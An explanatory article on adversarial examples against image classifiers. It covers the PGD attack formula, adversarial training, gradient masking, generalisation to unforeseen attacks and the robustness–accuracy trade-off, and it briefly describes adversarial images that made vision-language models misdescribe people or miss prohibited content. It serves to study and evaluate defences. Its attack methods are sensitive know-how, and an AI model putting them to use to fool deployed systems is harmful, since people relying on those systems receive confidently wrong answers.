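# Can a Defence That Keeps Clean Accuracy and Resists Gradient Attacks Be Trusted Against Attacks It Was Not Tested On?

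## Adversarial examples, gradient attacks and robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The input is usually a photograph. A person notices little or no difference, but an image classifier that labelled the original correctly now gives it a different label. The idea is older than deep learning. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the earliest known attacks of this family to 1988 and notes that researchers fooled linear spam filters this way in 2004. The deep-learning version dates from 2013, when two groups independently used gradients to construct such inputs for neural networks. One of them, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), coined the name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. On every network they studied, they managed to build a visually almost identical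 adversarial example for every image they tried.

A defence is any change to a model, its training or the handling of its input that is meant to stop these attacks. Researchers have published many defences, and NIST reports that defences have repeatedly passed weak tests and then failed against stronger attacks. Evaluating a new defence therefore requires examining the test as closely as the defence itself. The test uses a few definitions and one short algorithm.

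### Images, losses and the size of a change

A digital image is a list of numbers. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset with ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers in total. A classifier is a function that turns such a list into a probability for each class, and it predicts the class with the highest probability. The loss is a number that grows as the probability of the correct class shrinks. The common cross-entropy loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so it is about 0.11 when the model gives the correct class a probability of 90% and about 2.3 when it gives 10%.

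Training computes the slope of the loss with respect to the model's parameters and adjusts them to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and computes the slope with respect to the image. For a CIFAR-10 picture, this input gradient has 3,072 entries, one per pixel value, each giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. The same software computes both gradients, so anyone able to train a network also has the means to attack it.

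To define a "slight" change, researchers usually fix a perturbation set, the collection of changes the attacker may make, and measure the size of a change in one of two ways. An l-infinity bound of ε means that no pixel value may change by more than ε, though all of them may change at once. On CIFAR-10 the usual bound is 8/255 of the range, about 3%. An l-2 bound limits the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. The two bounds allow quite different attacks. Changing all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an l-2 length of about 1.74, roughly the same as turning one pixel from black to white and leaving the rest of the image untouched.

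Differences in notation can mislead a reader who compares papers. An ε of 8 and an ε of 0.031 are the same bound on scales of 0 to 255 and 0 to 1, and some papers divide the l-2 length by the number of pixels while others don't. Neither l-∞ nor l-2 distance is a good model of what people notice or of what real attackers do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call such bounds "highly limited" as a picture of real threats, but defend their use because a model that fails inside a small, well-defined set will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker. A model that resists attacks inside that set may still fail against such an attacker.

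### Why tiny changes are enough

The direction of a change to an image affects a classifier's accuracy far more than the size of the change. Ordinary camera noise, for example, does not ruin accuracy. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits whose pixel values ranged from 0 to 1. A person could hardly read the results, but about half the predictions remained correct. Crafted changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

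A linear classifier is enough to see why. Suppose a model multiplies each of the 3,072 pixel values by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "cat" if the total score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Let every weight be either +0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who wants to lower the score reduces each value that has a positive weight and raises each value that has a negative one, always by 8/255. Each change contributes only about 0.0003. But all the contributions have the same sign, and together they come to

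3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96.

If the score is a log-odds, as in logistic regression, a score of 0.8 means a 69% probability that the picture is a cat. The attack lowers the score to −0.16 and the probability to 46%, so the classifier labels the picture "dog".

If the attacker instead chooses the direction of each change by coin toss, most contributions cancel, and the typical shift is 0.01 × 8/255 × √3,072, or about 0.017. That is 55 times smaller than the deliberate shift, for a change of the same size. The factor is the square root of the number of pixel values, so it rises to about 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

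Over the short distances in question, a deep network's loss is often close to a linear function of the input, even though the network itself is nonlinear. When it is, the input gradient plays the same role as the weights in the example. Theorists are still studying how far the vulnerability extends across real architectures; *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) examines the convolutional networks long standard in image recognition.

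### Projected gradient descent

The linear example already contains an attack: take the sign of every entry of the input gradient and move each pixel value by ε in that direction. This one-step method is fast and fairly weak, because a real network's loss surface bends and the best direction at the start may be a poor one halfway along. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and looks at the slope again after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard gradient attack. In their l-infinity version the update is

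xₜ₊₁ = Π [ xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y) ) ].

xₜ is the altered image after t steps, y is the correct label and θ is the model's parameters, which stay fixed. L is the loss, and ∇ₓ L is its input gradient at the current image. The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, so every pixel value with a nonzero gradient changes by the same amount, the step size α. The projection Π then returns the result to the perturbation set if the step has left it. For example, if a pixel value was originally 100 on the scale of 0 to 255 and the bound is 8, a step from 107 to 109 is reduced to 108. Implementations also keep every pixel value within the valid range for an image.

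Despite the word "descent", the formula has a plus sign because this attacker wants to increase the loss, which lowers the probability of the correct class. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong answer, so they decrease the loss for that answer instead. For l-2 bounds, the attacker replaces the sign of the gradient with the gradient scaled to unit length.

PGD is a local search that follows the gradient, so it can end on a minor peak in the loss while a higher one lies elsewhere in the set. The common remedy is to start from a random point near the original image, repeat the run from several such points, and keep the best result. Mądry and colleagues examined how much this matters by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The peaks were far apart but nearly equal in height, and the team conjectured that no attack using only gradients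 would find much better ones. Their evidence came from ordinary networks and networks trained against PGD, both of which have usable gradients, so it doesn't apply to a defence that alters the gradients themselves.

An attacker needs to see inside the model to compute its gradient, and papers classify attacks by this kind of access. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model and the defence, except for random numbers that the defence draws afresh at each use. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read outputs, which may be full probabilities or just the predicted label. If the outputs are probabilities, the attacker can still estimate the gradient from many slightly different queries. NIST reports that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A black-box attacker can also make adversarial examples on a substitute model and use them against the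 target. Szegedy and colleagues found that a good share of the adversarial examples made for one network also fooled another trained on entirely separate data.

Evaluators normally assume the attacker has white-box access. Carlini and colleagues justify this with a principle from cryptography, where designers assume the enemy knows the algorithm and keep only a small, replaceable key secret.

### Training against the attack

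The same algorithm serves as the core of the best-known defence. Adversarial training replaces ordinary training images with adversarial examples generated on the spot, each with its correct label. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a single objective:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

In the inner problem, the attacker takes one image x with label y and looks for the change δ, within the perturbation set S, that makes the loss as large as possible. In the outer problem, the defender looks for parameters θ that keep this worst-case loss small on average over the data (E stands for that average). In practice, each round of training runs a few steps of PGD on a batch of images and then adjusts the parameters as usual on the altered batch. For CIFAR-10, the team used seven steps of size 2 within a bound of 8.

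The objective is appealing because it isn't tied to a particular attack. If the worst-case loss over all of S were close to zero, no change in S could fool the model, whoever devised it. But nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network of useful size, so training uses the changes PGD finds instead, which weakens the guarantee. A poor approximation can ruin the result altogether. When the team trained networks on one-step examples at large ε, the networks learned to handle that narrow family of changes but had no resistance to PGD.

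### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under attack, but the term is ambiguous. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) defines it strictly as the fraction of test images for which no successful change exists anywhere in the perturbation set. Experiments instead measure the fraction for which a particular attack found no successful change.

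Some papers report an attack success rate instead of robust accuracy. *The Role of Input Dimensionality* (2026) defines this rate over only the images the model classified correctly before the attack, so robust accuracy is clean accuracy multiplied by one minus the success rate. For example, if a model has 90% clean accuracy and the attack success rate is 50%, its measured robust accuracy is 45%.

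Exhaustive checking would close the gap between the strict definition and the measurement, but there are too many possible images to check. With a bound of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, each pixel value can take up to 17 settings, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of these values, which makes roughly 10 to the power 3,780 candidates for a single test image. Random sampling doesn't help much either. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion, and an attacker needs only that one failure. Evaluators therefore search for adversarial examples instead. A successful search proves that the image is not robust, because anyone can check the example it found. When a search fails, either there was nothing to find or the search was not good enough. Evaluators count every failed search as a robust image, so measured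 robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure.

Mądry and colleagues' results show that the bound falls as attacks get stronger. They attacked one trained network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with increasing effort. Its accuracy was 95.6% under the one-step attack, 93.2% under PGD with 40 steps, 91.8% under PGD with 100 steps, and 89.3% when the 100 steps were repeated from 20 random starts. Their CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell from 56.1% under one step to 50.0% under seven and 45.8% under twenty. Neither network changed between measurements. Testing the CIFAR-10 network with only the one-step attack would have overstated its robust accuracy by at least ten points, and readers could not have detected the error from that figure alone.

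The error was modest for these networks, whose gradients were informative, but it can be far larger. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) argued in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that any chosen attack is a tractable stand-in for the true worst case, and that improving a defence against that attack may not make it more robust to others. They cut the accuracy of several published defences to near zero with attacks that need no gradients.

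Attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A lower bound requires a certificate, which is a proof that the prediction on a given input is the same everywhere in the perturbation set. The two bounds can be far apart. For one text classifier attacked by synonym substitution, *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) could establish only that robust accuracy was between 0% (from certificates) and about 50% (from attacks).

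Many defences come without certificates, and how far they can be trusted depends on how hard somebody has tried to break them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) argue that one working attack refutes a defence, whereas its designer has to show that no attack can work. Evaluators therefore put weight on adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence using knowledge of how it works. An adaptive attack may use a different loss, another way of estimating gradients or no gradients at all, as long as it stays inside the stated perturbation set.

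In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) placed a small image-denoising network in front of an already trained classifier and trained only the denoiser, at a very low learning rate, for at most one pass over the data. Clean accuracy stayed the same, and a PGD attack with 50 steps and five restarts lowered accuracy by only a few percentage points. However, an attack that bypassed the denoiser succeeded almost every time. The adversarial examples still existed, but the gradients did not lead to them, a condition known as gradient masking.

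Without that last attack, we would have only the evidence that many defence papers offer, which is that the model keeps its clean accuracy and gradient attacks fail on it.

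## What a defence with "no assumptions about the attack" still assumes

Some defence papers claim to make no assumptions about the attack. The claim is common for purification, in which a generative model cleans each image before classification, because designers can train that model without attacking the classifier. But "no assumptions" can mean several things, and a defence that avoids one assumption may depend heavily on another.

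### Five possible assumptions

An attack algorithm is the procedure that searches for an adversarial example. The protection that adversarial training gives depends on which algorithm is used in training. For example, the networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on one-step examples at large ε had no resistance to PGD. A defence built without training on attacks avoids this dependence, and the phrase "no assumptions" often means only that.

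A defence may also assume that attackers lack some knowledge, such as the model's parameters, but secrecy gives limited protection. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered images using only publicly available image models as stand-ins, and the images misled commercial systems whose design and parameters the team had never seen.

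Most image defences assume that the attacker wants the model to choose a wrong label from a fixed list. Zhang and colleagues instead attacked vision-language models, which answer questions about images in ordinary text, and tried to make each model describe something other than what a human viewer sees. A user who trusts the model then gets a confident but wrong answer. In hundreds of attempts to make models misidentify people or miss prohibited content, success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six models.

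Attackers also have limited queries and computing time. Randomised defences, which draw fresh random numbers at each use, often rely on those limits being tight. Their noise hides the gradient from an attacker who queries once, but an attacker with more queries and computing time can recover it by repeating the query and averaging the answers.

The remaining assumption is the perturbation set. Every family of defence in this table has one, whether or not its designers write it down.

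| What the defence assumes about | Adversarial training | Purification | Randomised defences | Certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack algorithm | The training attack is close to the strongest one | Nothing, unless designers tune the cleaner on attacks | Nothing in the design | Nothing |
| Attacker's knowledge | Nothing | Nothing in principle | The attacker cannot predict the random draws | Nothing |
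| Perturbation set | The set used in training | Changes that the cleaner can remove without erasing the object | Changes small enough for the noise to drown out | The set named in the proof |
| Budget | Nothing | Often, that attacking through a slow cleaner costs too much | The attacker cannot average over enough draws | Nothing |
| Goal | A wrong label | A wrong label | A wrong label | A changed label |

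Only certificates remove the assumptions about algorithm, knowledge and budget together, and they do so by naming the perturbation set exactly.

### Built without attacks, or safe from all attacks

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence trained without attacks. Its classifier consists of units that behave like coupled oscillators, each pulling its neighbours towards agreement. The team first trained it to predict one altered view of an image from another, then trained it on ordinary labelled pictures. On CIFAR-10, it kept 76.63% accuracy against the version of AutoAttack, a widely used suite of attacks, designed for randomised models, with an l-infinity bound of 8/255. A conventional network with the same pretraining kept almost none.

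Habibi and colleagues call this empirical robustness, and they measured it against l-infinity and l-2 attacks, random noise and common image corruptions. Those tests don't show how the model would respond to a deliberate rotation or recolouring. Attacks also influenced the design, even though they played no part in training. The team compared several pretraining methods on the same network and chose the one that gave the highest robust accuracy. The dimension of the oscillators mattered just as much. Raising it from 2 to 4 improved clean accuracy but sharply reduced robust accuracy. A designer can discover that only by running attacks, so the finished model may resist those attacks better than others.

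A claim that a defence holds against all attacks has a different form. For a classifier f, a test image x with label y, and a perturbation set S, it reads

f(x + δ) = y for every δ in S.

This statement does not refer to any attack. If it is true, the attacker's algorithm, knowledge and computing power make no difference, because S contains no adversarial examples to find. But the claim still assumes that the attacker's input lies in S.

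A failed attack shows only that f(x + δ) = y for the changes δ that it tried. A PGD attack with 50 steps and five restarts tries about 250 changes per image. Twenty more attacks with 1,000 steps each would bring the total to about 20,000, which is still a tiny fraction of the possible changes.

What the attacks have in common matters more than their number. If a defence flattens the gradient, ten gradient attacks will all fail for the same reason, and the tenth failure adds almost no evidence that the defence is robust. Suppose a reader thinks a defence is equally likely to be robust or badly flawed. If an attack exposes nine out of ten flawed defences, the attack's failure lowers the probability of a flaw from 50% to about 9%. If it would expose only one in twenty, because this kind of defence masks its gradients, its failure lowers the probability to about 49%.

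As Athalye and colleagues argued, attackers have a much easier task than designers, because a single perturbation δ in the allowed set S refutes the claim, while the designer has to rule out every δ in S, including those that only a method not yet invented would find. In their study of nine published defences, they kept their attacks within the limits that each paper had stated. Attacks that exceed those limits often succeed easily, but they would not have contradicted the papers' claims. Leaving the limits unstated therefore makes a claim harder to test without making it stronger, because the designer can dismiss any successful attack by saying that the change was too large.

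### Why some limit has to stay

Without a limit on the size of the change, the claim would be false for any useful classifier. An attacker could then turn a photograph of a cat into a photograph of a dog. The classifier would correctly answer "dog", but the test would count this as an error because the recorded label is still "cat". Athalye and colleagues note that any classifier should have 0% robustness to unbounded changes. The one exception is a model that gives the same answer to every image, which has a clean accuracy of 10% on CIFAR-10 because the dataset has ten equally common classes.

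The limit is there to preserve the true label, but a bound on pixel values does this only roughly. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) instead defines an unforeseen attack, without using a norm, as one that the designer did not know about and that leaves the true label unchanged according to a human or another reliable judge. This definition is closer to what people want from a defence, but testing takes more work because somebody has to do the judging. *SCOOTER* (2025), which presents a framework for such judgements, reports 17,300 human ratings of adversarial images and as many of unmodified ones. The adversarial images came from six attacks that shift colours or use diffusion models, a type of image generator. The attacks targeted a network adversarially trained to resist l-infinity changes of up to 4/255.

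### Changes the designer did not train for

Robustness inside one perturbation set sometimes cannot extend to others. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved this for l-infinity and l-1 changes in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*. An l-1 bound limits the total size of the changes, so it allows large changes to a few values.

They used an artificial task with two classes, +1 and −1. Each input has one strong feature, which usually equals the label, and d weak features, which are mostly noise but very slightly correlated with the label. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with an average of 0.02 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. For an input of class +1, their sum averages 200 with a standard deviation of 100, so a classifier that uses the sign of the sum is right about 98% of the time. An l-infinity attacker can defeat this classifier by lowering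 every feature by 0.04, which lowers the sum by 400, to an average of −200. The same attack barely affects a classifier that uses only the strong feature. But an l-1 attacker with a total budget of 2 can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, while using the same budget on the weak features would lower their sum by only 2.

Each classifier resists the attack that defeats the other. Tramèr and Boneh proved that, for attacks of these sizes, every classifier's error rates under the two attacks average at least one half, which is no better than always giving the same answer. They also proved a nearly identical result for l-infinity changes and small rotations or shifts. The task is far simpler than classifying real photographs, and they warn that their results do not necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice.

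The conflict was milder in their experiments on CIFAR-10. A network trained on l-infinity changes of up to 4/255 kept 71.0% accuracy against such changes. Accuracy fell to 16.4% when the attacker could choose, for each image, between an l-infinity change and an l-1 change with a total of 2000/255, enough to turn about eight colour values from zero to full. When a rotation of up to 30 degrees with a shift of up to three pixels replaced the l-1 change as the second option, accuracy fell to 8.7%.

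Training on both types of change helped considerably. A network trained on l-infinity and l-1 attacks kept 61.1% accuracy when the attacker could choose between them, compared with the 66.2% that would have been possible without any conflict between the two. A network trained on l-infinity changes and rotations kept 65.7%. An attacker can also mix the two types, for example by using half the allowed rotation and half the allowed noise. Such mixtures reduced the 65.7% to 56.0%, even though the network had trained on both types.

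A defence may also appear robust to a new type of attack only because the attack used to test it is weak. On handwritten digits, Tramèr and Boneh found that a network trained against l-infinity attacks also had high accuracy against gradient attacks with l-1 and l-2 bounds, but attacks that use only the predicted label broke it. Its first layer had learned to filter out pixel values below a threshold, and most pixels in these images are zero. An l-2 attacker can push a few pixels past the threshold, but the gradient below it is zero, so it can't guide a gradient attack towards these changes.

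Kang and colleagues tested a wider range of changes. They trained 48 networks on ImageNet-100, a set of ordinary photographs in 100 classes, and attacked them in eight ways. Three were the norm-bounded attacks, one warps the image, one alters its JPEG compression, and three add fog, snow or a striped texture. The attacker adjusts these added effects to cause an error, for instance by changing the direction and brightness of the snowflakes. The team scored each network against an attack by adding up its accuracies at six strengths, dividing by the sum of the best accuracies that adversarial training on that attack had achieved, and multiplying by 100. The unforeseen score is the average over the six attacks other than l-infinity and l-2.

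An undefended network had an unforeseen score of 14.0. Training on l-infinity changes of up to 4 on the 0-to-255 scale raised it to 42.3, so a good deal of robustness carried over. Raising the bound to 32 increased the score against l-infinity attacks from 72.1 to 88.1 but lowered the unforeseen score to 31.8. Someone who tested only with l-infinity attacks would therefore have chosen the network with the lower unforeseen score. Training on l-2 changes gave a better unforeseen score of 50.7. Training on l-2 and l-infinity changes together took twice the computation and raised it only to 50.9.

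The strength of a test attack matters as well as its type. One of Kang and colleagues' l-2-trained networks seemed to resist small warps but failed against larger ones. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports that, even when the type of attack stays the same, ordinary adversarially trained networks lose much of their performance on CIFAR-10 if the attack's size differs from the one used in training.

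Another approach is to train on a perturbation set closer to human perception. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) measured the distance between two images by passing both through a neural network and comparing the activity in its layers. To check this measure, they showed people pairs of images for one second each and asked whether the two were the same. Across types of attack, the average distance correlated with how often people noticed a difference (r = 0.94). They then ran adversarial training with a bound on this distance and tested the result on five attacks not used in training: l-infinity, l-2, JPEG, spatial warping and recolouring. The table gives accuracies in per cent on ImageNet-100. "Any of the five" means the attacker may pick whichever attack works on each image.

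| Training | Clean | l-infinity | Warping | Recolouring | Any of the five | Perceptual attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| l-infinity | 81.7 | 55.7 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| l-2 | 75.3 | 46.1 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 12.3 | 0.5 |
| Recolouring | 90.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 69.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Perceptual | 72.6 | 45.0 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 32.5 | 2.4 |

Perceptual training more than doubled the best previous accuracy against the five attacks together. The network still failed on two thirds of the images, and its l-infinity accuracy was about ten points lower than that of the network trained against l-infinity attacks. An attack that searched the whole perceptual set reduced its accuracy to 2.4%. Perceptual training therefore helped the network handle a wider range of changes but did not make it robust across the set it was meant to cover.

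More recent work has not closed this gap. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) considers 21 attacks. The experimenters took a CIFAR-10 network that already resisted l-infinity changes, trained it for three more passes over the data against one type of attack at a time, and measured the effect on the other types. Training on norm-bounded attacks improved robustness to most semantic attacks, such as natural-looking corruptions, but training on most semantic attacks tended to reduce robustness to norm-bounded ones. A designer therefore cannot assume that training on more realistic changes will also protect against the norm-bounded attacks used in standard tests.

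*Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, describes a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine attacks, each at 20 strengths. Average robustness had improved, but in the worst case the models did worse than random guessing, which is possible because the attacker picks the most damaging option for each image. The review ranks worst-case robustness to multiple attacks first among five open research gaps.

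More training data has helped only a little. In Kang and colleagues' tests, training on about a billion images raised one large network's score against unforeseen attacks from 13.4 to 19.0. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tests models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images against changes such as geometric masks and artistic renderings. CLIP models, which learn from images paired with text, gained very little from more data without quality control.

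Designers have little theory to help them predict which changes a defence will handle. *Position* (2024), a paper on resilience to new attacks, says that researchers understand little about when robustness generalises, and that a form of regularisation that improves it also lowers clean accuracy. For now, testing is the only way to find out, and readers need to check a paper's use of the word "unseen" against its list of tests. In *AMRM-Pure* (2026), a purification paper, the unseen threats are l-1 and l-2 attacks on cleaners tuned for l-infinity. The best of these cleaners kept 70.18% accuracy under the l-2 attack on a set of house-number photographs. That is useful evidence that robustness carries over between norms, but little evidence of how the cleaners would handle warping or recolouring.

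### A claim that names its limits

The claim for Gradient Confusion, a defence from October 2026, is much narrower. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) addresses only attackers who cannot see inside the model and who work from the probabilities it returns. Such an attacker makes a small change to the image, queries the model again, and checks whether the gap between the two highest probabilities has shrunk. The attacker uses many such comparisons to estimate the gradient, or simply to decide which changes to keep.

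The defence alters the returned probabilities and leaves the classifier alone. Let p be the model's true probabilities and q the ones it returns, and let g(p) and g(q) be the gradients of the gap with respect to the image under each. The defence looks for the q that makes

g(p) · g(q)

as small as possible, while the sum of the absolute differences between p and q stays within a set limit (0.5 in the experiments) and the top label stays the same. A small or negative product means that the slope the attacker sees points away from the true one. In practice the defence solves an approximation, because g(q) depends on the answer it is looking for.

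Javeri and colleagues proved that an attacker who accepts or rejects random steps will decide wrongly with a probability of at least the angle between the true and false gradients divided by 180 degrees, minus a correction that shrinks with the step size. At 50 degrees, this minimum is about 28% before the correction. On ten ImageNet images, the measured angles ranged from about 25 to 84 degrees. When the angle is below 90 degrees, a small step along the false gradient still makes progress, so the defence slows this kind of attacker more than it misdirects them. At 50 degrees, such a step makes about 64% of the progress of an equal step along the true gradient.

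The slowdown can be large when queries are limited. With 1,000 queries per image on CIFAR-10, the success rate of Square Attack, a random-search method, fell from 87.76% to 4.15% under an l-2 bound and from 99.38% to 30.71% under an l-infinity bound. Clean accuracy did not change, because the defence never alters the top label. The defence added about 15% to the computing time per prediction and made the probabilities less accurate, which matters to users who rely on them as a measure of confidence.

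Keeping the label unchanged also limits the protection, because every adversarial example for the original classifier still fools the defended one. Robust accuracy in the strict sense is therefore unchanged. An attacker who uses only the predicted label gets the same answers with or without the defence, and the defence doesn't hinder one who builds examples on a substitute model. The paper's claim excludes both kinds of attacker, so these limits don't contradict it.

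Within the scope of the claim, the adaptive tests are less convincing than the main results. One averages ten answers to cancel out randomness, but Gradient Confusion is deterministic, so the answers are identical and averaging them gains nothing. The other, taken from work on a different defence, reverses direction when progress stalls. It succeeded on 30.12% of images with an ImageNet vision transformer. Neither attack uses the published formula by which the defence distorts its probabilities.

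## How much clean accuracy robustness costs

Gradient Confusion keeps clean accuracy unchanged only because it never changes a predicted label. Defences that do change predicted labels have usually lost some clean accuracy. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests published models with AutoAttack, lists an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy at an l-infinity bound of 8/255. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD has 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy.

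Researchers disagree about whether making a network robust must reduce its clean accuracy or does so only because of how people train networks today. The answer affects how suspicious to be of a defence whose designers report no loss.

### A task in which the cost is unavoidable

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves a trade-off between accuracy and robustness on an artificial task. The task has two classes, +1 and −1, one reliable feature and d weak ones, the same structure that Tramèr and Boneh later used to compare l-infinity with l-1 attacks. The reliable feature equals the label with probability p, say 95%, and the opposite label otherwise. Each weak feature is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and mean η times the label, where η is small.

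As in that task, the weak features predict the label well only when combined. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of their average is right about 99.9% of the time, while the reliable feature is right only 95% of the time. Training only for clean accuracy therefore favours the weak features.

An attacker allowed to change each feature by up to 2η (0.06) can make the weak features look just like those of an unaltered input from the other class. The classifier that averages them is then wrong 99.9% of the time. The reliable feature is either +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot flip its sign.

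Tsipras and colleagues proved that, against this attacker, any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

p / (1 − p) × δ.

With p = 0.95, the fraction is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy (δ = 0.01) has at most 19% robust accuracy. One with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76% robust accuracy. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

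The factor of 19 comes from inputs whose features disagree. Suppose the reliable feature is −1 but the weak features follow the pattern of class +1. Without an attacker, this happens to the 5% of class +1 inputs whose reliable feature is wrong. With an attacker, it happens to 95% of class −1 inputs, because the attacker can reverse the weak features but not the reliable one. The two groups are indistinguishable, so the classifier must give them the same label. Labelling them +1 gains 5 points of clean accuracy and loses 95 points of robust accuracy, which is 19 points lost for each point gained.

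More training data would not remove the conflict between clean accuracy and robustness, which comes from the data distribution itself. Even a classifier built with perfect knowledge of the task cannot maximize both.

Tsipras and colleagues also looked for the effect in real images. On MNIST, an ordinary linear classifier gave weight to features that were only weakly correlated with the label, while a robust one gave no weight to features whose correlation fell below a threshold. When they trained ordinary classifiers on more of the weak features, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy with the full training sets but improved it with few training images, most clearly on MNIST, because the altered images worked like extra data.

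These experiments fit the theory, but the proof covers only one invented distribution. For the result to carry over to photographs, an attacker must be able to make a cat's weak features indistinguishable from a dog's, and the remaining features must not be perfectly reliable, but the proof cannot establish either condition.

### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, gave a simple way to account for the cost. They split robust error, which is one minus robust accuracy, into two parts:

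robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is the share of unmodified inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an allowed change can move across a decision boundary, the surface where the predicted label changes.

A CIFAR-10 network trained with their own defence, TRADES, has 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% accuracy under PGD with 20 steps. Its natural error is therefore 15.08%, its robust error is 43.39%, and its boundary error is the difference, 28.31%. The ordinary network on RobustBench has a natural error of 5.22% and a boundary error of 94.78%. Compared with that network, the TRADES network has about 66 points less boundary error and about 10 points more natural error.

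A test set gives the natural error exactly, but the measured boundary error depends on the attack. AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of the same TRADES network to 53.08%, which raises its measured boundary error to 31.84% without changing its natural error. Unchanged clean accuracy together with high robust accuracy would mean that a method removed most of the boundary error without adding natural error, but a weak attack makes boundary error look smaller than it is.

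The equation holds for every classifier, but it does not force a trade-off, since both errors could be zero. Zhang and colleagues gave a toy example where they cannot both be zero. The inputs lie on a line from 0 to 1, which is divided into segments of length ε with alternating labels. The most accurate classifier makes no natural errors, but every point lies within ε of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a natural error of 50% and no boundary, so its robust error is also 50%.

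TRADES turns the equation into a training objective:

min over f of E [ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′)) ].

Here f(x) is the model's output for the image x, and x′ is any altered version of x that the perturbation set allows. The first term is the ordinary loss on the unmodified image. The second compares the model's output on the altered image with its output on the original, not with the true label as in Mądry and colleagues' objective. Minimising this second term pushes the decision boundary away from the training images. The search for x′ has to start from a slightly noisy copy of the image, because at the image itself the two outputs are identical and the gradient is zero.

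The designer chooses the weight 1/λ according to how much clean accuracy they are willing to give up. The table shows its effect on a small CIFAR-10 network. Accuracies are in per cent, and the attack is 20-step PGD.

| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 |
| 0.4 | 87.91 | 41.50 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 |
| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 |

As the weight rises, each additional point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy by 18 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4. Raising it from 1 to 5 increased robust accuracy by only 6 points and lowered clean accuracy by 5. On MNIST, the same range of weights raised robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65% and lowered clean accuracy by just a quarter of a point, probably because the task is easier. A defence that barely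 lowers clean accuracy on handwritten digits may therefore still lower it substantially on photographs.

### Classes in real datasets lie far apart

The trade-off on the toy line arises because its classes touch. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) checked whether classes in real datasets also touch by measuring the l-infinity distance from each image to the nearest image of a different class. If every distance is more than twice the attack bound, the perturbation sets around images of different classes cannot overlap. All values below are on a scale of 0 to 1.

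| Dataset | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image | Usual attack bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

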